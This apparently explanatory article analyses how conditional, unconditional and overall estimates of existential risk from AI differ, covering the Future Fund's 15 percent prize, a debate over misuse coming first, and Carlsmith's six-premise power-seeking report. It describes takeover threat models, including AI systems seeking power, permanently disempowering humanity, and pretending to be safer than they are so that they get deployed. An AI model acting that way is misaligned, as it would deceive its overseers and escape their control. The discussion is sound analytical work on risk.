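# Conditional and unconditional estimates of existential risk from AI, and how problems that come first change the figure

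## What conditional, unconditional and overall risk figures mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so researchers, forecasters and company executives give personal probabilities, which range from a small fraction of 1 percent to more than 90 percent. The figures differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions without noticing.

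Suppose a forecaster is estimating the risk that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, ends humanity's prospects. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some other danger ruins humanity first. If it doesn't, she is sure that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI able to do nearly all economically important mental work, though definitions vary. Her conditional estimate, the chance of a misalignment catastrophe once AGI exists, is 15 percent, a figure that became the subject of a dispute in 2022. Her unconditional estimate, the chance that such a catastrophe will really happen, is 12 percent, because she thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that anyone gets as far as AGI. Her overall estimate, the chance of catastrophe from either cause, is 32 percent. All three estimates follow from the same beliefs.

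Her 15 percent is a conditional figure, the probability of an event given that something else is true. Her 12 percent is unconditional, an average over all the ways things may go, including those in which the condition fails. The 32 percent is the overall risk, the probability of an existential catastrophe from any of the causes under discussion. The earlier danger is a filter, which humanity must survive before the later danger can arise. Possible filters include misuse of AI, where people deliberately use it to cause harm, and an engineered pandemic that doesn't involve AI.

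### The two formulas

Let s be the chance that humanity survives the earlier danger, g the chance that developers then build AGI by whatever date the question names, and m the chance of a misalignment catastrophe given both. Then:

unconditional misalignment risk = s × g × m

overall risk = (1 − s) + s × g × m

The first formula multiplies the chances of three things that must happen in turn. The second adds the chance that humanity does not survive the earlier danger. Both simplify by assuming that failing to survive the earlier danger is itself an existential catastrophe, and that there is no misalignment catastrophe without AGI. They also assume that humanity faces the earlier danger only once. A danger that persists alongside AI development needs a model that accounts for time.

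Under these assumptions, humanity never builds AGI if it does not survive the earlier danger, so a risk figure conditional on AGI is also conditional on surviving until then. Multiplying that figure by s × g gives the unconditional risk, and dividing the unconditional risk by s × g gives the conditional figure.

The philosopher Toby Ord did this conversion in an interview about *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. Aird (2020), who compiled a public spreadsheet of existential risk estimates for the organisation Convergence Analysis, quotes the passage. Ord gave a 50 percent chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, and an 80 percent chance that humanity gets through that transition still in charge of its future. The remaining 20 percent is his m. His 50 percent is already s times g, since he did not make it depend on surviving anything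 first. Multiplying the 50 percent by the 20 percent gives his well-known 10 percent. Aird lists the 10 percent on the sheet for unconditional estimates and the 20 percent on the sheet for conditional ones, so someone who read only the conditional sheet could think Ord twice as worried as someone who read only the other. Aird also notes that the 20 percent may apply only to a transition within the next hundred years, so Ord might give a different chance for a later one.

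### When misalignment risk rises and overall risk falls

Out of 100 futures, the forecaster with s = 0.8, g = 1 and m = 0.15 expects the earlier danger to end 20 and misalignment to end 12. The other 68 avoid both. If the earlier danger is removed, so that s = 1, and g and m stay the same, misalignment ends 15 futures and the other 85 avoid it. Unconditional misalignment risk rises from 12 to 15 percent, even though overall risk falls from 32 to 15 percent.

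The figure rises from 12 to 15 because 3 of the 20 futures that the earlier danger would have ended are now lost to misalignment instead. The other 17 escape both dangers. The rise is not bad news, since no future that was safe before is in danger now and AI is no harder to align. Statisticians use the term "competing risks" for cases where only the first cause to occur counts. Removing one cause leaves more cases for the others, just as curing tuberculosis in a country lets more of its people live long enough to die of heart disease.

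More generally, each percentage point added to s lowers overall risk by 1 − g × m points, which is 0.85 here. If g and m stay fixed, raising s therefore can't increase overall risk. But g and m may change. Whatever removes the earlier danger might also raise m, which would shrink the gain, though with these numbers m would have to exceed 32 percent before overall risk was higher than at the start. It might instead lower m. A fall in a later risk that results from solving an earlier problem is called de-risking, and much of the argument over AI risk figures is about how much of it to expect.

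### Learning that humanity survived, and making it survive

There are two ways for s to become 1, and m may differ between them. People may find out that humanity has survived the earlier danger, or somebody may intervene to ensure that it does. In the first case, survival is evidence about humanity, perhaps about its competence, perhaps only about its luck. In the second, it may be evidence of little except that the intervention worked.

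An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that, as far as anyone knows, humanity is equally likely to be competent or careless with dangerous technology. If competent, it has a 96 percent chance of surviving the earlier danger and then a 5 percent chance of a misalignment catastrophe. If careless, the chances are 64 percent and 30 percent. With g still at 1, the average chance of survival is 80 percent, as before. Of the 80 surviving futures in every hundred, humanity is competent in 48 and careless in 32, so m among the survivors is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30, or 15 percent, also as before. Someone who learns that humanity survived the earlier danger should therefore raise the chance that it is competent from 50 to 60 percent, and 15 percent is the right figure for the misalignment risk that follows.

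Suppose somebody neutralises the earlier danger by a method that works equally well for the competent and the careless. Both groups then survive it at the same rate, so the chance of competence stays at 50 percent and m is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30, or 17.5 percent. Anyone who had taken m from the original survivors would have forecast 15 percent, which is too low because 18 of the 20 futures saved are careless ones. Overall risk still falls from 32 to 17.5 percent.

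The gap can close or reverse. If a competent humanity and a careless one both had an 80 percent chance of surviving, survival would not be evidence of competence, and m would be 17.5 percent in both cases. If the intervention worked by making humanity more competent, say by setting up inspectors for misuse who later catch misaligned systems too, m could end up below 15 percent. The later figure therefore depends on how misuse is solved as well as whether it is.

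The case of pure luck is an example of independence, because whether humanity survives the earlier danger makes no difference to the chance of the later catastrophe. Multiplying s, g and m does not require independence, as long as m is the chance of catastrophe given survival and AGI. But people unknowingly assume independence when they estimate m without considering the earlier danger and then multiply by s. In the example, they would multiply 17.5 percent by 0.8 and get 14 percent, when the right answer is 12 percent. They also assume independence when they change s but leave m the same.

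### What an unconditional figure still assumes

An unconditional figure averages only over the conditions that somebody thought to include. Its largest component is usually a forecast of what people will do about the risk. A commenter on *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), the post that announced Aird's spreadsheet, asked whether the numbers assumed that humanity takes every possible preventive measure. Aird replied that they did not. The main sheet holds people's estimates of what will actually happen, and the same people would presumably give lower estimates if told to expect an unusual amount of preventive effort.

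Another commenter on that post worried that a stranger who is told there is a 5 percent chance everyone will die may hear a fixed fact about the world. "If humanity won't take this seriously, there's a 10 percent chance" might prompt more thought. Aird replied with hypothetical figures of 5 percent unconditionally, 1 percent if humanity takes the problem somewhat more seriously than expected, and below 0.1 percent if it takes the problem as seriously as it should. An unconditional figure averages over such cases. If neglect means a 10 percent risk and serious effort a 1 percent risk, with nothing in between, then an unconditional 5 percent implies a 44 percent chance of neglect. Two people could agree on both conditional figures and still publish unconditional estimates of 2 percent and 9 percent, because one trusts governments and companies to act and the other does not. Their disagreement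 would look technical even though it was entirely about politics.

Real figures change just as much. Aird records three from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah for an existential catastrophe in which AI works against humans: about 5 percent overall, about 10 percent without additional intervention by longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future), and about 70 percent if AI capability jumps suddenly rather than growing gradually. Sudden jumps contribute 0.7 times their probability to the total, so a total of 5 percent allows at most a 7 percent chance of a sudden jump. Aird believes that Shah later raised the 5 percent to about 9 percent because of greater pessimism about sudden jumps, which would increase that maximum to about 13 percent. These figures rely on Aird's reading of remarks that Shah may not have meant very literally, and Shah was much less sure of the 70 percent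 than of the others. Still, checking whether someone's conditional and unconditional figures can both be true takes little effort and often exposes an unstated assumption.

Some people go further and want only conditional figures. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that "you want action-conditional doom", the risk given that people take a particular action. The post itself recommends at least separating the risk if developers build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. One commenter objected that developers will have different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first figure could greatly overstate the danger, and that listeners would mistake it for a forecast anyway. That objection seems fair for this particular condition,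 but it has little force against conditional figures in general, since a condition can describe the techniques people expect.

### P(doom)

In conversation and most newspaper coverage, people reduce all of this to one number, P(doom), the probability of a disastrous outcome from AI. The term developed as shorthand on the discussion forum LessWrong and spread widely in 2023. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists four things people mean by it: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after AGI if AGI arrives, and that we die shortly after superintelligence if that arrives. In the terms used here, the first two are unconditional figures with different dates, and so different values of g, while the last two are versions of m. Someone convinced that AGI is a century away and would kill everyone should put the first close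 to zero and the third close to 100 percent.

People also use these figures to refer to different events. A commenter on King's post imagines Alice, whose 90 percent refers to humanity losing control of its future, talking to Bob, whose 5 percent refers to extinction. Bob also thinks loss of control is very likely but doesn't call it doom, so they both leave believing that they disagree about AI. Another commenter asks how to count catastrophes unrelated to AI. King concedes that one person may report a high figure out of fear of bioterrorism and a listener will take it as fear of AI, which again confuses overall risk with misalignment risk.

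Public lists of P(doom) figures put these answers side by side. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, defines the term in its *List of p(doom) values* as the probability of very bad outcomes as a result of AI. This includes AI takeover, mass death from a biological weapon that AI creates, social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war that AI causes. An answer on that definition would count much of what misuse could do, so it would be closer to (1 − s) + s × g × m than to s × g × m. Yet according to a note in the list, the number given by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, refers specifically to AI takeover. PauseAI also warns that speakers often give no time horizon. In another version, it sets the AI figures beside the yearly risk of a shark attack, which does have a time horizon. That version also reports that the domain experts in one study gave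 3 percent for existential risk from AI and 12 percent for an AI catastrophe, a fourfold difference due only to the choice of event. A list from Simon Fraser University, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, includes a similar caution about conditions, dates and definitions.

Identical figures can measure different things. Aird's spreadsheet has three entries at about 10 percent. Ord's is the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. Shah's assumes no additional intervention by longtermists. The third, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the amount by which failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future. This is not the probability of an event, since either a 10 percent chance of losing everything or a 20 percent chance of losing half would produce the same figure. Christiano called the number made up and said that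 he would give different ones if asked again. Two entries at 5 percent also measure different things. The median respondent at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk estimated the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts in a 2017 survey estimated the chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with no date in the entry.

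Averaging a list like this does not produce a meaningful estimate, because a probability by 2100, a probability given AGI and a loss of expected value are different quantities. The entries are also not independent evidence. Aird warns on the front sheet of the spreadsheet's 2023 version that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers before giving their own.

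## The Future Fund's 15 percent and the objection that misuse comes first

The 15 percent in the forecaster's example comes from a prize competition. In September 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for writing that changed its assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, gave three probabilities for entrants to attack:

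- 15 percent that humanity dies out or drastically damages its future potential by losing control of AGI, given that somebody develops AGI by 2070
- 20 percent that somebody develops AGI by 1 January 2043
- 60 percent that somebody does so by 1 January 2100

Anyone who persuaded the Fund to lower the 15 percent to 7, or to raise it to 35, would win $500,000. Moving it below 3 or above 75 would win the full $1.5 million. Beckstead said the numbers were his own rather than the whole team's. They were odds he would consider fair in a bet, and he had not used a detailed statistical model to produce them. For the 15 percent he drew on an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, though he thought Carlsmith's final figure was perhaps a little low.

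### What counts towards the 15 percent

Beckstead's test for AGI was economic. He asked readers to imagine a world where, for any job a person can do, a program will do it for $25 an hour or less. For the purposes of the prize, AGI exists once AI systems transform the world as profoundly as such programs would. He added that human extinction would automatically meet the definition, since it might not show up as economic growth.

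Taken literally, that addition would have counted a catastrophe from misuse as proof that AGI had arrived. A commenter, finnhambly, noticed this and asked about a case in which someone wipes out humanity with a synthetic virus they could not have made without AI. Beckstead replied in *All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies* that he would not count this as AGI. He would probably count an AI that formed the intention itself and released the pathogen without human direction, even if it could not yet replace all human workers.

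Beckstead's 15 percent leaves out futures in which misuse causes an existential catastrophe before AGI, so it describes only futures in which humanity got through whatever misuse came first. Suppose that, out of 100 futures, misuse causes an existential catastrophe before AGI in 10, developers reach AGI in 40 others, and misalignment causes a catastrophe in 6 of those 40. The conditional risk is 6 out of 40, or 15 percent. If the 10 misuse futures also counted as AGI futures, it would be 6 out of 50, or 12 percent.

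Beckstead also left out deliberate harm done with AGI itself. The announcement listed "concentration of power", in which whoever is ahead in AI misuses the advantage, as a separate problem and gave no probability for it. One commenter, Noah Scales, wrote that he would compete only if he could estimate that danger instead. Another, elifland, asked whether it would count if an AI faithfully served someone whose values gave no weight to animal suffering and so locked in a terrible future. Beckstead replied that it would not, though it would be a really big deal.

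### The unconditional figure was already about 6 percent

Beckstead's announcement doesn't include a probability of AGI by 2070, but that probability must lie between his estimates of 20 percent by 2043 and 60 percent by 2100. The unconditional figure is therefore between 3 percent (0.2 × 15) and 9 percent (0.6 × 15).

Beckstead's description of his timeline narrows the range. He wrote that his probability density from late 2022 until 2100 was roughly a trapezoid, with about twice as much weight at the beginning as at the end. A straight line that falls by half over that period, with 60 percent of the probability under it, puts 19.6 percent before 2043, almost exactly his own 20. The same line puts about 41 percent before 2070, and multiplying that by 15 percent gives 6.2 percent. Beckstead didn't give this figure himself, but it is probably close to what he believed. Accounting for the chance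 that AGI doesn't arrive by 2070 therefore closes most of the gap between 15 percent and 5, without any adjustment for misuse.

Zach Stein-Perlman asked in a comment on the Future Fund's announcement whether the timelines assumed that AI would not cause a major slowdown, for example through government policy, a major conflict over AI or developers holding back for safety. Beckstead replied, "No, they are unconditional." In the notation used here, the 41 percent is therefore s × g, not g alone.

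The 15 percent also depends on how much people do to reduce the risk. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, passed on Michael Dickens's point that the Fund's own existence lowers the risk, so a high estimate attracts money that brings the risk below the estimate. Colbourn thought a figure above 35 percent would be much easier to defend "as things stand", meaning if work on alignment and AI governance makes no appreciable further progress. Within two months of the announcement, FTX had filed for bankruptcy and the Fund's team had resigned. Beckstead had written of allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, and if his 15 percent allowed for what that money would achieve, one of its assumptions had failed before the deadline for entries.

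### The essay

The LessWrong user yieldthought wrote the reply about misuse, *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* (2022). The high-order bit of a binary number is the digit that contributes most to its size, so the title means that misalignment is not the largest part of the danger.

yieldthought argues that progress towards AGI comes in steps, and that each new system reaches a research group first and everyone else soon afterwards. OpenAI stopped users of its image generator DALL-E from making pornography or pictures of famous people. When Stable Diffusion gave the public a similar ability, people promptly made both, including pornographic pictures of famous people. yieldthought expects a very capable but not quite superhuman system, called AGI-1, to arrive before AGI, and expects people to use it for harm too. The essay's examples range from a revenge attack on a former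 partner to a man who asks GPT-5 how to eliminate all other men.

In a comment under the essay, yieldthought argues that misuse will come before misalignment. Alignment, on this view, becomes a problem mainly when people can no longer check what an AI produces. Nobody believes that Stable Diffusion is hiding hypnotic messages in its pictures to make everyone breed cats. This is possible in theory, but the model has no representation of such a plan and no ability to carry it out. But people can already do harm with Stable Diffusion, or with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Humanity will therefore have to solve the misuse problem first to have much chance of facing misalignment.

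From this, yieldthought concludes that the Fund's figure makes sense only as 15 percent given AGI and given that humanity survives the deliberate use of AGI-1 for harm. In the comment, yieldthought writes that "you could argue" the unconditional risk from misalignment is "well below 5%", for three reasons. Misuse may wipe out humanity first, which lowers s. Solving misuse may also reduce the danger from misalignment, which lowers m. And misuse may be so hard to deal with that it slows or stops AI research before 2070, which lowers g. For this last reason, yieldthought cites moratoriums on nuclear and biological weapons research and claims that they dramatically slowed those fields. The comment doesn't include a separate number for any of the three effects.

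The second condition changes very little, because a world with AGI has nearly always survived earlier misuse. There are exceptions because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. A dictatorship could use AGI-1 to seize power permanently, ruining humanity's prospects, and still go on to develop AGI. If this happened in 5 percent of futures with AGI, and misalignment could not cause a second existential catastrophe in them, a 15 percent risk in the other futures would average 14.25 percent across all futures with AGI. The essay is right that the 15 percent assumes humanity survives earlier misuse, but Beckstead's wording already implied this.

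### If misuse strikes first

Suppose early catastrophe were the only reason to lower the estimate from 15 percent to 5. With g at 1 and m at 15 percent, s must be one third, so misuse would need a two-in-three chance of causing an existential catastrophe before AGI. Overall risk would then be 67 plus 5, or 72 percent. Someone who believed this would be right to call the misalignment figure low, but would also be far more pessimistic than Beckstead.

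Starting from 6.2 percent, a much smaller reduction would be enough. An s of 0.8 would bring the figure to 5 percent if Beckstead's timelines had ignored early catastrophe. He called them unconditional, so in principle they already account for it. This is open to some doubt, because catastrophe is not among his reasons why AGI might not arrive this century, which were too little data, inadequate hardware, limited human ability, stagnation and obstacles he had not thought of. A critic could fairly say that he underrated catastrophe and that 41 percent is too high, which would be an argument for a different timeline. Anyone who accepts the 41 percent has already accounted for early misuse and shouldn't subtract it again.

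A LessWrong user called tailcalled agreed that people would abuse systems short of superintelligence, but pointed out that the abuse would have to be existential in scale to stop humanity from reaching the alignment problem, and did not expect it to be. By that standard, most of the essay's examples, such as a revenge attack or a manipulated election, do not lower s, terrible as they may be. Such harms could still affect g by provoking restrictions, or m by teaching people caution, but those effects belong to the other parts of the argument.

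yieldthought, in *All of yieldthought's Comments + Replies*, answered with someone who tells every new AI release to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity. Surely, the reply went, this would produce dangerous behaviour somewhat earlier than harmless instructions would. Tailcalled granted the possibility but thought it would happen extremely close to ordinary AI risk, so that preventing it would buy little extra time for solving alignment.

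They disagree about how long the interval is between AI becoming capable enough for catastrophic misuse and the arrival of AGI, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that once AI is capable enough, misuse has a 2 percent chance each month of causing an existential catastrophe. If AGI follows after six months, s is 0.89, and a 15 percent conditional risk becomes 13.3 percent. If AGI follows after five years, s is 0.30 and the result is 4.5 percent. The essay's argument depends on an interval of something like five years. The phrase in yieldthought's reply, "at least some degree earlier", is compatible with either interval.

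Another user, the gears to ascension, worried that a powerful reinforcement learner (a system that learns by trial and error from rewards) might suddenly absorb all the capabilities of existing models, spread like a plague that outgrows its environment, and crash along with most of life. yieldthought replied, much as before, that anything such a system could do by accident, it could do much earlier if somebody rewarded it for doing so.

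It is plausible that AI will be capable of catastrophic misuse first, since causing harm deliberately takes less skill than causing it by accident. But misuse also requires a malicious person to have access to the system. In the essay's account, a research group has each new model before the public does, and a misaligned model could cause a disaster during that time, before terrorists or pranksters had access. A sudden jump in capability could also let a misalignment disaster come first, because there would be no period in which AGI-1 was the best system available. The essay assumes there will be no explosive takeoff, citing the physical limits of computing and production, but it does not estimate the speed. Which problem comes first is partly an empirical question, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence.

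### If solving misuse makes alignment easier

The essay's boldest claim is that anyone who stops AGI from doing harm on a cunning adversary's orders has almost certainly also stopped it from doing unintended harm. In the comment, yieldthought adds that once the misuse problem is solved, alignment is arguably a matter of efficiency and no longer an existential risk, but concedes that stronger AIs might defeat the techniques that worked on weaker ones.

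The same comment describes the 15 percent as conditional on humanity having solved misuse. If it is, the figure already includes whatever help the solution provides, and a further discount counts that help twice. The discount is legitimate only if Beckstead arrived at 15 percent without considering how the surviving worlds had survived, and in that case the right response is to lower his conditional figure. Of the three reasons in the comment, this is the only one that challenges the 15 percent itself, so it is the only one that could have won anything on the main question of the prize. An argument good enough to bring m down to 5 percent would have earned $500,000, but arguing that AGI-1 will kill us before AGI can would not have changed m.

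One can also believe in de-risking and keep the 15 percent, since that figure may be an average over worlds that solved misuse in a way that helps with alignment and worlds that avoided misuse only by luck.

The first commenter to reply thought yieldthought had the requirements the wrong way round. The commenter argued that an AI can refuse a cunning adversary only if two things are true. It must not do harm of its own accord, whoever is in charge, even though almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather power and resources. And somebody must make sure that people with bad intentions cannot direct it, or that their requests get filtered out. The first requirement is the alignment problem. On this view, "solve misuse and alignment comes almost free" is true only because solving misuse includes solving alignment, which is as hard as before. In reply, yieldthought praised the distinction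 and conceded that it would be roughly right if AGI appeared all at once, but argued that AGI will come in stages, so humanity will start working on misuse while systems are still too weak for misalignment to be dangerous.

I think the commenter has the better argument against "almost certainly", although the point about stages has some force. If developers prevent misuse by training models to refuse, they are practising part of what alignment requires, on systems weak enough that mistakes are recoverable. Governments and companies might instead prevent misuse by acting on people, through criminal law, police work, identity checks and limits on who can buy access. Nearly all the essay's precedents are of this kind, drawn from experience with knives, firearms and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons. Threatening would-be murderers with prison does nothing to stop an AI system that acts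 on its own. Some of these measures could still help with alignment, and some could increase the later risk.

Two commenters compared the problems by imagining two buttons. Button A leaves alignment technology as it is but makes all governments coordinate on AGI, with alignment as civilisation's first priority. Button B leaves people as they are but supplies an alien program that will satisfactorily align any AGI. One commenter preferred A, because under B whoever holds the program must still persuade a company racing towards superintelligence to use it. The other preferred B but thought that a world with A would probably succeed 95 to 99.9 percent of the time, which amounts to an m of 0.1 to 5 percent. The essay's claim would hold if solving misuse were like pressing A, but pressing A would do much more than stop terrorists and pranksters, and a world could stop them while its AI companies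 went on racing each other.

### If misuse slows AI research

A slowdown alone would have to cut the chance of AGI by 2070 to one third to turn 15 percent into 5. Beckstead's own chance was already about 41 percent, and he had told Stein-Perlman that this estimate was not conditional on avoiding major slowdowns. His announcement also mentions an expected slowing in the growth of inputs to AI development as one possible basis for the shape of the curve. He may have allowed too little for a public backlash against misuse. Even so, a reader who takes his timeline and then applies another discount for slowdowns has counted some of them twice. This error can be large enough to settle the argument by itself. Starting from 6.2 percent, taking a fifth off for early catastrophe and then another fifth for slowdowns gives 4 percent, which looks like support for the essay but contains no new information.

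A delay also lowers the figure for 2070 without necessarily lowering the risk. If restrictions push AGI from 2065 to 2075, that future no longer meets the prize's condition, but humanity still faces the alignment problem ten years later. On Beckstead's timeline, AGI has about a 19 percent chance of arriving between 2070 and 2100. If the 15 percent also applied to those later arrivals, which he did not claim, they would add 2.8 points, for a total of 9 percent by 2100. Researchers might use the extra years to make AI safer, but that would lower m rather than g. Only a permanent stop removes the risk by lowering g, and the comment doesn't distinguish slowing from stopping.

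### All three at once

The three reasons can be combined. The table compares how much each would have to contribute alone with the result when all three apply moderately.

| What changes | s | g | m | Misalignment risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and AGI is certain | 1 | 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Misuse strikes first | 0.33 | 1 | 15% | 5% | 72% |
| Solving misuse helps with alignment | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
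| Misuse slows AI research | 1 | 0.33 | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Some of each | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

With a 10 percent chance of catastrophic misuse, an 80 percent chance that survivors build AGI, and half the original conditional risk, misalignment risk is 5.4 percent. None of those values is extreme. If the chance of surviving and reaching AGI by 2070 is Beckstead's 41 percent, halving m gives 3.1 percent. "Well below 5%" is therefore a defensible estimate of the unconditional risk from misalignment by 2070. But most of the drop comes from the 2070 deadline, and much of the rest comes from halving m, for which the essay offers little evidence.

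In the last column, the overall risk in the bottom row is 15.4 percent, slightly more than at the start, because misuse contributes 10 points of it. A reader who saw only the misalignment figure fall from 15 to 5.4 percent might wrongly conclude that AI had become much safer. The misalignment figure is 5 percent in all three middle rows, even though humanity probably does not survive in one of them. This is presumably consistent with the essay, which mainly argues that the larger danger lies elsewhere.

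### Where the money should go

The essay makes two claims that need different support. The first is that the unconditional figure for misalignment is low. The second, which yieldthought states at the outset, is that people give alignment too much weight and money, and that surviving misuse deserves the investment more. The author assumes that spending on AI safety leans heavily towards alignment, and cites no amounts.

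A low figure for misalignment does not by itself show that a grantmaker should spend on misuse. The figure could be low because misuse is likely to kill everyone first, which would be a strong reason to spend on misuse. But it could also be low because AGI will probably not arrive by 2070, which would be no reason to do so. A grantmaker needs to know how much a given amount of money would reduce overall risk.

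Suppose s is 0.9, g is 0.8 and m is still 15 percent. Misuse contributes 10 points and misalignment 10.8, for an overall risk of 20.8 percent. Eliminating misalignment would leave 10 percent, a reduction of 10.8 points. Eliminating misuse would leave 12 percent, a reduction of only 8.8 points, because some of the futures that avoid a misuse catastrophe would still have a misalignment catastrophe later. If eliminating misuse also halved m, it would leave 6 percent, a reduction of 14.8 points. So at these values the ranking depends on whether eliminating misuse also lowers m, which is the weakest part of the argument. If s were 0.7, eliminating misuse would reduce risk more than eliminating misalignment even if m stayed at 15 percent.

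Cost could reverse any of these rankings. Commenting on the Future Fund's prize, Dickens wrote that it would be very hard to persuade someone to lower the 15 percent to 1.5, and probably much easier to change their estimate of the cost of solving alignment by a factor of ten, though both changes would affect the value of a grant equally. Nobody in the exchange over the essay estimated the cost of reducing either risk by one percentage point.

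The size of the change also matters to a funder. In the same comments, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a funder who gives two possibilities equal odds, splits the budget equally between them and then moves to 51 and 49 percent. The funder shifts 1 percent of the money and spends that 1 percent about 1 percent better. A change ten times as large is worth roughly a hundred times as much. Lukas Finnveden noted that the example assumes a particular rate of diminishing returns, but thought the pattern held more widely. By this reasoning, hearing that the unconditional risk was 5 percent would be worth far more to a grantmaker who had assumed it was 15 than to one who had already done the multiplication and reached 6.

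The competition had no prize for the essay's main claim. Dickens pointed out that an entrant would probably win nothing for showing that AI mattered as much as the Fund thought but that another cause mattered more. Another commenter, weeatquince, listed other arguments the rules excluded, including that people can do little about AI risk and that the real danger is wars that make every other risk worse. Beckstead replied to Dickens that the Fund had wanted to start with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

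After the Future Fund closed, Open Philanthropy, another large grantmaker, asked the question again. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 and called the contest the spiritual successor to the Fund's. They asked for the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, again conditional on AGI by 2070. Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions. The announcement had no question about AGI by 2100, so even complete answers to both questions could leave readers without an upper limit on the chance of AGI by 2070, which they would need to turn the conditional answer into an unconditional one.

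## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and Bates's recalculation

Beckstead published only a conditional figure. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) had already estimated an unconditional one. He split the danger into six premises, estimated how likely each was if the ones before it were true, and multiplied these probabilities to get a risk of about 5 percent by 2070. Because he published every probability, readers can also start at any step and calculate the risk if the earlier premises are true. His estimate and Beckstead's are not independent, since Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy and thanked Beckstead for guidance throughout.

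### The six premises

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and has a reasonably accurate picture of what it could achieve by gaining power over people. This definition is easier to meet than Beckstead's economic test for AGI.

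The table's third column is the running product. The last column is the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if that row's premise and all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | All premises so far | Risk once these are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
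| Difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| High-impact failure: some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

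Carlsmith based the 65 percent for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress. He did not defend that forecast in the report, and he encouraged readers with different forecasts to use their own. His main reason for doubt about incentives was that collections of specialised systems, none of them a strategic planner, might do most of the useful work.

The 40 percent for difficulty depends on how hard it is to build a safe system compared with a dangerous one that still looks good enough to deploy. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways. But developers only need one that won't do so in the circumstances it meets, and they can also limit its abilities and monitor it. A dangerous system might look good enough to deploy because it pretends to be safer than it is, though Carlsmith thought this a fairly specific behaviour and expected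 people to be on the lookout for it. A company might also overestimate its control over a very profitable system, or know the risk and deploy it anyway because its competitors are doing the same.

Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first, so a trillion dollars of damage would mean that people had seen warnings and not responded well enough. He still put this step at 65 percent, because he was pessimistic about international coordination and thought less responsible developers would put pressure on the rest. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of permanent disempowerment. He thought the world might respond adequately at that point, but this was far from certain.

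### What each condition does to the figure

Carlsmith's estimates imply a risk of 5 percent by 2070. This rises to 8 percent if APS systems become feasible, and to 25 percent if people also have strong reasons to build them and safe ones are much harder to build. A researcher who takes it for granted that alignment is hard may find 5 percent strangely low, but 25 percent is the better comparison for her own figure because it also assumes that alignment is hard.

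Carlsmith's premises don't match s, g and m exactly. He has no separate premise about surviving earlier dangers, but an earlier catastrophe that stopped AI research would make his feasibility premise false. His 65 percent for feasibility is therefore roughly s × g, though not exactly, because AI could be feasible without anybody building it. Counting incentives as part of the condition lowers s × g to 52 percent and raises m from 8 to 10 percent. Both values of m are well below Beckstead's 15 percent, which fits Beckstead's remark that Carlsmith's figure was perhaps a little low.

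In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent. The note gives only the new total, so we can't tell how much more dangerous he had come to think the systems were. If he kept feasibility at 65 percent, a total of 10 percent implies a conditional risk of 15.4 percent, almost exactly Beckstead's figure. If he raised feasibility to 80 percent, the same total implies a conditional risk of 12.5 percent.

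Carlsmith also counts only catastrophes that happen by 2070, so systems that become feasible in 2065 have only five years to cause one. The 8 percent is therefore lower than the chance that APS systems feasible by 2070 ever lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that later dates would raise his numbers.

His total also leaves out AI that gives power to the wrong people, and so most of what earlier parts of the argument called misuse. One of the report's anonymous reviewers objected that this ignores how misuse could supply the warnings that lead people to fix misalignment. Carlsmith's own account of how societies correct mistakes allows for this, since he expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. If humanity survived a misuse disaster and became careful enough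 to reduce the probabilities of high-impact failure and disempowerment by a quarter each, the total would fall from 5.1 to 2.9 percent, which would be an example of de-risking. However, Carlsmith had already allowed for warnings when he chose those two probabilities, so a reader who applies the full reduction may be counting some warnings twice.

### Why the product is a lower bound

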